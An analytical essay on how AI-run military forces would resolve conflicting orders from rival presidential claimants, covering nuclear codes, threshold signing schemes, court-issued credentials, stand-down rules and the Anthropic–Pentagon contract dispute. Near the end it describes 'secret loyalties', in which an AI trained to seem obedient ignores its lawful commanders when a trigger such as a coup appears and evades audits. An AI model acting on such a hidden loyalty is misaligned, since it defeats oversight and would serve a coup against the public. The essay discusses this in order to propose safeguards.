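Developers could instead build machines that refuse certain orders, such as orders to fire on unarmed crowds, and Forethought favours training them to obey the law. Such a machine would have refused to fire on the protesters whom soldiers shot in Bangkok in 1992. It would also refuse every time, without needing courage or waiting to see what others did. But according to Forethought, existing military AI only follows instructions, and its operators are responsible for keeping within the law. The White House memorandum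 requires systems to operate lawfully and to respect the chain of command, but its public text gives no rule for unlawful orders from that chain.

Commanders may not trust a machine to judge an order's legality in the middle of a battle, and a leader with good lawyers could make an illegal order look lawful enough to pass the machine's test. A constitutional crisis would be harder than a clear case, because the authorities themselves disagree about what the law requires. In November 1955 General Lott owed obedience to Brazil's acting president but concluded that the acting president was helping to break the law. A machine trained to obey only lawful orders would also have had to determine whether to obey him, using rules written long before by people who may never have imagined the case.

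## Who decides once machines carry out the orders

Before a machine carries out an order, it can check that the order is genuine. In a typical design, the commander's device signs each order with a private key, which is a secret number, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key. The machine may also check whether the key is on a list of cancelled credentials. If the order passes, a particular key signed it and nobody has altered it since. But these checks can't show who used the key, or whether that person is still entitled to the office it was issued for. An election or a court decides who is entitled to the office, and somebody then has to update the list.

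### Codes without a president

Nuclear forces have dealt with this gap the longest. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the American political scientist Peter Feaver called their basic difficulty the "always/never" problem. Leaders want the weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use and never to work otherwise, but measures that help with one aim tend to harm the other. A coded lock stops a rogue crew from using a bomb, but it also leaves a loyal crew unable to use it if an attack destroys the capital before anyone sends the code.

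The United States began fitting such locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that they would not slow a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the people running the locks had quietly put being able to launch when ordered ahead of preventing an unauthorized launch.

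An American president identifies himself with a code before officers pass on a launch order. In 1973, while training for missile duty, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Launch officers could check whether an order was authentic, and the Air Force did not want them to inquire further.

During the August 1991 coup attempt, the Soviet Union's lawful president lost the use of his nuclear credentials. Three men had briefcases for authorising a nuclear strike: President Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. On 18 August the plotters cut the telephone lines at Gorbachev's holiday villa in Crimea. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the officers who carried his briefcase also lost their link to Moscow, and they flew back there with the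 briefcase the next day. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters, and nobody had revoked his credentials.

The briefcases only passed on permission, and officers would still have had to send the launch orders. Blair reported that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to ignore any such order from the plotters. None came, so the agreement was never tested. The commanders could make it because they knew that the plotters had cut off the president, information that no code would have contained.

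Ordinary handovers depend on human knowledge as well. On 20 January 2021 Donald Trump flew to Florida with one nuclear briefcase while another waited in Washington for Joe Biden. At noon Trump's codes stopped working and Biden's became valid. The handover went smoothly because the officials who ran the system agreed on who would be president then.

### Two presidents at noon

Suppose a country has replaced most of its soldiers with machines that obey orders signed with a presidential key. The electoral commission declares the challenger the narrow winner, but the president alleges fraud and refuses to leave. On inauguration day, one office issues the challenger a key, and another office, loyal to the president, declines to cancel the old one. At noon, each claimant orders the machines to secure the capital and arrest the other.

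When two conflicting orders are both valid, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. If it follows the latest order, the machines will change sides every time somebody sends a new one. If it follows the order signed with the newer key, the office that issues keys can choose the president. Officers would once have settled the conflict by calling one another, stalling or refusing, but now someone or something else has to settle it.

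The simplest design leaves the machines with the sitting leader until he gives up his key. The country then always has a commander, even if an enemy attacks during the dispute, but the president can stay in power even if he lost the election. Deadlock arises only if he dies or loses the key, and a rival's best hope is to capture it with the help of an aide or a bodyguard. Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave office after Côte d'Ivoire's election of 2010. He fell in April 2011, after French and United Nations helicopters had attacked his heavy weapons and many of his soldiers had deserted, which machines tied to his key would not have done.

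The remaining operators and maintainers could decide instead, by refusing to enter an order or by grounding the machines. They are the closest substitute for the old officer corps, and they would probably help whichever claimant they expected to win. They would deadlock if two control centres backed different claimants. But a ruler can design a system to need very few of them. Blair explained that five two-person crews share control of a squadron of Minuteman missiles and that launch commands from any two crews are enough, so the missiles would launch even if three crews refused. A ruler who feared refusal could build a drone force the same way, then choose the technicians himself. A rival might find it easier to storm one control room than to win over an army.

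### The supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A software company could also influence the outcome by building limits into its product or withholding a new version. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a government may react when a supplier sets limits.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's AI model for national security work, in March 2025. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

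That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It doubted Claude's reliability in weapons, and it argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

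Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two usage limits. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond those limits. Michael's concern was still reasonable, because a commander who has to call a company in the middle of an operation depends on people whom no voter chose.

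On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had backed away from saying that Anthropic had backdoor access, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

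Joel Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington took a view closer to his, voting two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law. That law has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority gave these words their plain meanings, taking "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to grant. The company's motive therefore did not matter.

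Anthropic told the judges that it had no remote kill switch. They answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also saw the case as a contract dispute. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when negotiations failed.

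Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive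 in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

The majority was right that training gives a company influence, but that influence takes months to exert. A supplier in Anthropic's position could do nothing at noon on inauguration day, because both claimants would be giving orders to models it could no longer reach. It would have had influence earlier, when it helped write the rule for conflicting orders, but its customer then was the sitting government.

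A supplier with a remote switch could choose the winner in minutes. If two suppliers had switches, they might choose differently and leave the machines fighting each other or frozen. Any government with legal power over such a company would try to control the switch, so a foreign president might end up choosing the president of a country that bought its machines abroad. The Pentagon's objection to a private veto is strong in that case. But the objection depends on everyone knowing who the lawful government is, and in the test case both claimants would raise the same objection.

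### Three keys out of five

Several institutions could hold keys and approve orders jointly. Suppose the president, the heads of the two houses of parliament, the chief justice and the head of the electoral commission each hold a key, and the machines act inside the country only if three of them sign. With *n* keyholders and *k* required signatures, a plotter needs *k* keyholders to command the machines and *n* − *k* + 1 to stop everyone else from commanding them. In this example, both numbers are three. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so two contradictory orders can pass only if at least one keyholder signs both.

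How much protection this gives depends on who chose the keyholders. Suppose a president wants to arrest his opponents illegally. Let *c* be the number of keyholders certain to sign, and suppose each of the others signs with probability 0.2, independently. For *c* up to 3, the chance that the order passes is

$$\sum_{j=3-c}^{5-c}\binom{5-c}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,5-c-j}$$

The table compares this with a stricter rule that requires four signatures.

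| Keyholders certain to sign | Three of five required | Four of five required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% |
| One | 18% | 3% |
| Two | 49% | 10% |
| Three | 100% | 36% |

The president holds one of the keys himself, so his chance of getting an unlawful order through starts at 18 per cent. One loyal ally among the other keyholders raises it to about half, and a second gives him all three signatures he needs. Requiring four signatures is safer but also stops more lawful orders, which is Feaver's always/never problem again. If each keyholder has a 90 per cent chance of being available and willing to sign a lawful order, the order passes 99 per cent of the time under the three-signature rule and 92 per cent under the four-signature rule.

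The disputed election causes a different problem because two people hold valid keys for the presidential seat. If the other four keyholders split evenly, each claimant has three signatures, and the machines receive two contradictory orders that both satisfy the rule. Contradictory orders were supposed to be impossible because any two majorities would share a keyholder, but these two share only the presidential seat, and a different person signs for it in each. If the designers suspend the disputed key, neither side can get more than two signatures and the machines do nothing.

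Such a deadlock may be useful because it gives politicians time to bargain, as it did in Brazil in 1961. But the rule would favour whichever party had filled the other four offices, so parties would fight over those appointments years before any crisis. Turkey's generals understood the importance of appointments and kept control of promotions.

### A ruling the machines accept

The machines could instead accept a ruling naming the president, signed by a court or legislature, and reject the other claimant's key from then on. This would leave the decision with the body that usually has it by law. Niger's Constitutional Court ruled against Mamadou Tandja in 2009, and he dissolved it. If the army's machines had accepted only the court's signature, he would have lost command of them.

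Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* in 1788 that the judiciary was the least dangerous branch because it controlled neither the sword nor the purse. A court that could switch an army from one claimant to another would control the sword, and politicians would have much more reason to fill it with allies. Thailand's Constitutional Court has removed five prime ministers from the same political camp without that power. The system would favour whoever had appointed the judges, and a court that split evenly or delayed its ruling would leave it unclear who commanded the army.

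The designers would also have to decide which body has the last word on who won an election. In Côte d'Ivoire in December 2010, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner with 54 per cent of the vote. The next day the Constitutional Council, led by an ally of the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, cancelled results from much of the north and gave Gbagbo 51 per cent. Whether machines obeyed Gbagbo or Ouattara would have depended on which body's signature they accepted. The council had the better formal claim, since the constitution made it the final judge of elections, but the United Nations and most foreign governments recognised Ouattara.

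A legislature has the advantage of being elected, but it may be a party to the dispute, as Ecuador's Congress was in 1997 when it replaced the president with its own leader. Machines that followed its votes would have enforced the change at once, leaving no time for the compromise the high command eventually backed.

### Standing down

The system could also follow a rule of its own, most obviously to stop taking domestic orders whenever two valid credentials conflict, so that neither claimant can use the machines against the other.

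Having the machines stand down would rarely be neutral, even if it looks that way. Suppose the machines are as strong as 20,000 soldiers, the president has 6,000 loyal guards and police, and the challenger has 1,000. While the machines are active, whichever side controls them has far more force than the other. Once they stand down, the president has a six-to-one advantage. In Thailand the advantage would go to the side with the king's own regiments, and in Brazil it might go to the side with the most state governors, who control large police forces.

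A claimant with more human forces therefore gains by prolonging the dispute. If the president expects a court to rule against him, he may prefer to trigger the stand-down and rely on his guards. Someone with no real claim could do the same by forging or stealing a credential. To prevent this, the system would need a test for what counts as a genuine dispute, and people would try to gain control of whoever applied it.

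The best argument for standing down is that it prevents a massacre by machine and returns the decision to people who can still refuse. But those people might be a few thousand guards the president picked for their loyalty, with no large army around them to make them hesitate. If neither side had enough people to win, the country could go without a government for weeks. The rule would also need an exception for foreign attack, which a claimant could exploit by calling his opponents foreign agents.

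A system with more discretion might read the constitution and the election results and decide for itself who is president. Benjamin Constant wanted an arbiter with nothing to win. A machine has no career or fortune to protect, but the people who trained it and those who supply its information do. If a claimant controlled the official vote count, the system could reason correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

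### Safeguards in force and on paper

Most of these arrangements are for deciding between people who hold credentials openly. Forethought also describes secret loyalties, in which a developer trains an AI system to appear obedient to its lawful commanders while serving somebody else. Such a system could pass every inspection and then ignore all the keys when a coup began. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide their aims until a trigger appears. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to create secret loyalties, particularly once AI systems have replaced the employees who might have noticed.

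Forethought's summary recommends safeguards to both developers and governments. Developers would write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications and government contracts, and several independent groups would test whether the models followed them. Developers would also audit models for secret loyalties and protect them against tampering, even by their own senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and make sure no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

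Buying from several suppliers is a good defence against secret loyalties, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company. But it would not stop a president whose key works on every supplier's machines. Limiting what any one person can direct would address that problem, though in many countries it would conflict with the president's role as commander-in-chief. The limit would also be hard to set, because a coup may need very little force. In 1967, 120 men nearly took power in Ghana.

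Forethought admits that a project far ahead of its overseers may be able to hide loyalties from audits, because the overseers don't know how to find them. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that he could not remove some of them alone, such as oversight by other parts of government or terms of service that the software enforces.

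The Anthropic case makes the second of these examples less reassuring. Anthropic's limits were only in a contract, and the government still treated the company as a security risk. Limits that the software enforced would fit the appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate" and "deny" more closely. A government could agree to such limits in advance, as part of what it was buying. But a supplier that insisted on them against the government's wishes would take a serious legal risk.

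Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should support these protections from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy. But leaders do know their position, and a president who already has control has less reason to share it. The argument is more persuasive well before an election that either side might lose.

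Some of the protections already exist. Nuclear forces use codes and require two people to act together. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, Pentagon policy requires human judgement, but the proposal to make that requirement law is still a draft. Neither set of rules specifies whose order counts when two people claim the same office.

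American policy on AI contracts has moved away from Forethought's proposal. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and the White House has since told agencies to make sure suppliers cannot disable their systems. The Pentagon buys from several AI companies, but no public rule requires it to do so to prevent a coup.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

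No army has publicly adopted any of the arrangements proposed for when two rivals claim the presidency: joint keys for drones, software that accepts a court's ruling on who commands, and a rule for standing down when credentials conflict.
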